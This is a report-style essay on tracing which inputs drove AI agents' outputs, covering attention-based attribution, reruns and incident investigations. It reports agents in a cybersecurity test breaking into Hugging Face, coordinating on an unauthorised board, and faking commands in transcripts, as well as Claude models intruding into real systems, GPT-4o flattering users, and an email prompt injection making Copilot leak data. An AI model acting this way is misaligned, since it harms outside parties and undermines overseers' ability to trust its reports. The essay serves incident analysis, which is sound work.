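The conversations were short, averaging about 2,100 tokens in ConFETTI and 7,100 in τ-Bench. The longest had about 12,500, so a full window is 80 times as long. A session that fills the window could have much longer chains, and an early mistake in a trace can misdirect the rest of it.

All four models that did the tracing had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might spread their attention differently, and the results don't show whether that would help or hurt the tracing.

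Language models also produced the reference maps. GPT-5.4 chose the phrases, and four OpenAI models each drew a map for every phrase. The researchers usually selected a map that listed exactly the same messages as at least one other. One researcher decided 52 difficult cases by hand. In an early check, three of the researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's maps and found 95% acceptable. Still, similar models can agree on the same mistake, and no person drew a map from scratch.

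Tracing takes more computation with every step. With three branches at each step and eight links, the last level alone could require 3⁸, or 6,561, scoring operations. In practice, tracing took only three to four times as long as a single pass, because many branches ended early and linking tool results to their calls took no extra computation.

Suppose a trace of a million-token session needs ten scoring steps, each covering half the transcript on average. A method that reads attention once per step would process 5 million tokens, which would cost $40 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. ContextCite with 64 random removals per step would process about 160 million tokens and cost $1,300.

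### Tracing information and tracing computation

Like AttnTrace, Tokengeist can use an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages in τ-Bench, but the small open models did all the tracing from the saved transcripts alone.

Such a trace shows where the information behind a claim was available, but doesn't prove that the original model took it from there. Suppose the customer mentions having insurance in message 5, and the booking record confirms it in message 9. Llama might attend to message 5 when it reads the transcript, while GPT-4.1 had relied on message 9 or had assumed that such bookings usually include insurance. The transcript would be the same in all these cases.

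The reference maps have the same limitation, because the models that produced them also worked from the finished text. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with these maps, not with the model's "internal causal graph". The text-similarity method compares the meanings of sentences and uses no data from inside the model, so it can't detect what GPT-4.1 computed. With step-by-step tracing, it still found 77% of the original sources on τ-Bench by following similar information from one message to another.

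A trace can also list source messages when the answer didn't come from any of them. By default, Tokengeist keeps the three highest-scoring messages however low they score, and attention always falls somewhere. If the agent had known the refund rule from training, or invented it, the software could still produce a plausible chain of messages. This is the opposite of the manual-page problem, where a page that supported the answer got no credit.

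A trace is closer to the original computation when it uses the model that wrote the text. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B rewrite the agents' messages in some of the conversations, then used each model to trace the text it had written. Step-by-step tracing again did better than a single pass. For 36 messages, the researchers also compared Llama's attention during writing with the attention they recomputed afterwards. The two were almost identical, but only when the recomputation included the original system prompt. Without it, the three top-ranked sources were the same for fewer than one message in ten. An incomplete input record can therefore make the trace unreliable even when the investigator has the right model.

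Attention still shows only where the model attended, not whether the claim would have been different without that source. A chain of genuine dependencies doesn't show this either. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But the boulder didn't save the hiker, who would also have survived if it had never moved.

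An agent's transcript can contain the same pattern. Suppose an agent sees a suspicious price on a web page, writes a note to check the manufacturer's site, does so, and reports the price it finds there. A trace could lead from the report back through the note to the web page. But if the agent would have checked the manufacturer's site anyway, the page made no difference to the reported price.

Reading the agent's notes more closely won't settle what influenced the model. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning stores intermediate results for later computation, but that the plain English meaning of the text may not describe that computation.

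A stronger test is to rerun the model from the point in question. *Thought Anchors* (2025) does this for single sentences in a model's reasoning, letting the model continue 100 times from the original sentence or from one with a different meaning and comparing the final answers. To test whether a document influenced an agent, an investigator would restart the agent from just before it read the document, remove the document, and count how often the agent still made the same claim or took the same action. This requires the original model version, the exact input at that moment, and tools that return the same results as before.

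## What investigations of real incidents have established

Most public records of AI incidents contain too little information for anyone to try rerunning the incident. The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD take their cases from news articles, which don't include the model's input or the agent's logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need, using an approach borrowed from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes.

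### What investigators ask for

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the possible causes into three groups:

- System factors are present before the agent starts a task. They include its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding, the software that assembles the model's input and connects it to tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular task. They include the user's request, the tools available and whatever the agent reads.
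- Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that agents think like people.

In the earlier example, an agent obeys a hidden instruction on a web page and sends out a file. The page is a contextual factor, and scaffolding that fails to filter it is a system factor. If the agent mistakes the hidden text for the user's request, that is a cognitive error. All three can apply at once, and each suggests a different fix.

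To find out which ones apply, Ezell and colleagues ask developers for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Only some of these items would allow a test of influence:

| Item | Evidence of exposure | Use in a test of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, web pages and tool results | Shows the candidate set | Supplies the input to rerun |
| Scaffolding logs | Show whether software cut or changed a source before the model read it | Help rebuild the exact input |
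| The model's reasoning and actions | Show which sources it mentioned | Suggest which source to remove first |
| Model version, temperature (how random the word choice is) and random seed | None | Needed to repeat the original conditions |
| Access to the model | None | Needed for any rerun |
| Tool versions and state, such as the contents of a shopping cart | Show what the agent could have found | Let the tools return the same results again |

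Ezell and colleagues classify the model's settings and access to the model as useful mainly for reconstructing an incident. Without these, an investigator could not test whether a document influenced the model, even if the developer handed over every other item.

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The researchers knew the source of the harmful instructions because they had planted it. But the public information didn't show whether Copilot had treated the hidden text as a user's request or had identified it as something else and followed it anyway. Investigators would need the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to find out.

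### Three lines in Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, and it replies to users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began posting hateful replies, in some of which it called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the explanation that xAI posted four days later. It blamed three lines in Grok's instructions:

- Grok should be blunt and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct".
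- It should reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering.
- It should reply "just like a human", be engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce opinions that users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

xAI said it had identified the lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". It gave no details, but an ablation of this kind would normally start with posts that had drawn hateful replies. The developer has the model answer each post many times with the full instructions and counts the hateful replies, then deletes a line and counts again.

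This was feasible because the instructions were short, the behaviour kept recurring, and xAI could run its own model as often as it liked. Three suspect lines can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Testing each combination on 50 posts, with 20 replies per post, would take 8,000 runs. With 2,000 tokens per input, the experiment would cost $128 at Claude Fable 5.2's price.

Changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together, so it is important to test them in combination. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination.

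xAI's explanation is plausible, since an instruction to match the tone of a hateful thread could easily produce a hateful reply. But outsiders couldn't check it. The statement gives no number of runs and no rates of hateful replies with and without each line. To repeat the experiment, an outsider would have needed the complete instructions from that day, the threads, the same version of Grok and a way to run it with edited instructions. xAI also had an interest in blaming a few lines that it could delete, instead of the model's training.

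The explanation also covers a pattern of replies rather than any single reply. Each reply depended on both the instructions and what users had written in that thread, so removing either might have prevented it.

Investigating one strange output from a million-token input would be much harder. The investigator would have 10,000 passages to suspect instead of a few lines, and no series of similar outputs to compare for common features. The same 8,000 runs would cost $64,000 before any savings from caching.

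### A joke about glue

Sometimes a source can be identified from the output itself. Google's AI Overviews, which puts a written answer above the search results, suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza. Fortune (2024) traced the advice to an apparent joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier.

Tracing the glue advice did not require a retrieval log. Futurism credits internet users with finding the comment, which it calls "almost certainly" the source, and 404 Media named the commenter. The comment gave the same quantity of glue as the model's answer, and hardly anyone gives such advice, so the match is strong evidence of copying. A common statement, such as one that a customer has 30 days to pay, would be harder to trace because it could have come from any of thousands of contracts.

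The match doesn't show how the comment reached the model. Google had a data-sharing agreement with Reddit, so the model might have learned the joke in training, but AI Overviews is built on search results and more likely found it through a search. Google could have settled this from its own records. When the Daily Dot asked how heavily AI Overviews weighted Reddit comments, Google didn't immediately answer.

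9to5Google reported that AI Overviews soon began using news articles about the glue incident to recommend glue again. By then, the same advice appeared on many pages, so its wording no longer showed which page it came from.

A keyword search would also find such distinctive wording in a long context, but it wouldn't find the source of an action, such as sending a file, or of an ordinary statement that appears in many documents.

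### What moved the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying why the agents did this. Two worked for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

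Their two main records were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its unedited reasoning.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 50 hours per million tokens, a person would need 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens, and about 160 working years to read 1,300 of that length. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

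Having two records let the researchers check for gaps. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. This kind of check showed that the first 285 or so transcripts, which OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion, covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. In the final collection, the researchers matched 93 of the 100 messages to the exact actions that had posted them and found probable authors for six more. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An operator could use the same kind of comparison to look for missing entries like those in Copilot's log.

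The researchers inferred the agents' motives mainly from their written reasoning. An AI agent labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and each could have several:

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the software that scored the test | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
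| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the software that the test had asked them to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

METR reports that the researchers had no time to inspect these labels carefully.

Messages from other agents probably mattered more than the 25 assignments suggest. Over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack once it began, and many had learned of it there. But the analysis included only agents that used the board, so it had no comparison group of similar agents that had never seen the board.

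To estimate the effect of individual messages, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out the most important messages that each agent had written and read. They matched the two lists and had the model score each reading from 1 to 5 by how much it had changed what the reader did. In some charts they squared these scores, so a 5 counted 25 times as much as a 1.

This comes close to measuring influence, but the scores are the model's judgments about finished transcripts. A transcript could show that an agent had read a message and then changed its plan, but not what the agent would have done without the message.

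The agents' written reasoning sometimes gave better evidence. Several agents set up personal mailboxes on the board. The first appeared on 9 July, and another agent made one about five hours later. The researchers think this second agent had the idea independently, because its reasoning described introducing a new convention. A later agent looked at an existing mailbox and wrote that it would use "this new convention". Both agents acted after a mailbox already existed, so only their reasoning could distinguish copying from independent invention.

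The researchers could also link a document to a false belief that drove much of the agents' work. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, the agents concluded that a model would check their transcripts to see how they had completed the task. OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents also assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, but the researchers couldn't identify the source of this assumption. They suggest it might have come from training, the same paper or other background knowledge. An investigator could test whether the paper was the source by removing it from the input and running the agents again.

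None of the main analyses METR lists involved a rerun of this kind. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The outside researchers couldn't query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

Other problems limited their confidence:

- Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. In two of the 100 traced cases, the missing part contained the message itself, and the agent later wondered about messages it didn't remember sending.
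- About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had faked. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out better fakes.
- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In a check of 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error of that size could put a message after the action it supposedly caused.
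- The AI agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to accept the attackers' view of events. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers couldn't exclude the possibility that it had misled them.

OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The researchers were still less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

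The evidence shows clearly which messages the agents read and what reasons they gave, but less clearly which messages changed their behaviour. The most useful evidence on influence came from tracing each message to the agents that wrote and read it. This was possible even in extremely long transcripts because the messages were separate items with recognisable text.

### A diagnosis that changed

Anthropic's investigations show the risk of relying on written reasoning. Its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Investigators therefore had to ask whether Claude broke in because it believed those instructions.

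noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes how the answer changed. The first diagnosis, in July 2026, relied on what the models had written about their beliefs. The September diagnosis used evidence from resampling, which means letting a model continue repeatedly from a saved point in a transcript. Anthropic also tested the models outside the original transcripts and examined their internal activity. The new diagnosis included recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

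The same caution applies to the OpenAI agents' stated motives. Their reasoning may have been accurate, but no one has published a comparable test.

Anthropic's first search for incidents was also incomplete. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a separate batch of transcripts. A wider scan found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 (a version saved before training had finished).

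### What a rerun needs

The first requirement is to have the same model. Running the released version of Opus 4.6, for example, would not show what its checkpoint would have done. Customers also can't rerun models that commercial providers have retired, but anyone with a saved copy of an open model can still rerun it.

OpenAI encrypted its research model and restricted access to it after the model attacked another company. That was sensible, but containment can conflict with investigation. Encryption doesn't destroy a model, so OpenAI could presumably let investigators run it later in a secure environment. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up ways to give investigators access to the original version after severe incidents, either on site or through a special interface.

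The second requirement is the same input, including anything that arrives while the agent works. Recorded tool results are enough for an agent that only reads fixed documents. With a message board, the recording stops being useful once the rerun takes a different course, because if an agent asks a new question, the saved messages don't contain the replies others would have sent. An investigator could still test what the agent does next after it reads a message, but tracing the effects over several days would require rerunning the other agents too.

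The third requirement is a way to handle randomness, because identical inputs can produce different outputs, as they did in the earlier experiment on web citations. Recording the random seed may help reproduce the original output, but not reliably, because providers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences between batches can change a word and everything after it.

To measure a document's influence, an investigator has to compare how often the behaviour occurs with and without that document, even if the replay is perfect. The number of runs this takes depends mostly on how rare the behaviour is. The table shows roughly how many runs would give an 80% chance of detecting one document's effect, using a standard statistical test at the 5% level. The costs are for a full window at Claude Fable 5.2's input prices. Caching reduces them a lot because each version of the input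 stays the same from run to run.

| Rate with the document | Rate without it | Total runs | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40 | $320 | $24 |
| 10% | 2% | 280 | $2,200 | $72 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 2,100 | $17,000 | $440 |

These costs exclude the output and cover only the agent's next step, but testing one suspected document appears affordable even in a very long input. Testing all 10,000 passages this way is too expensive, so the investigator still needs a short list of suspected passages.

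Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 100 reruns. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in its ExploitGym experiments, enough for very unusual behaviour to appear somewhere. An investigator who reruns one agent a few times and sees no harmful behaviour has learned little about why the original run went wrong.

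Finally, investigators need enough access for long enough. xAI could change Grok's instructions and rerun the model, while outsiders had only the company's conclusions. The researchers at OpenAI could read unedited reasoning, but they had to request each set of records and couldn't use the main model. Anthropic has agreed to give METR eight weeks to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, with the option of an extension. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.
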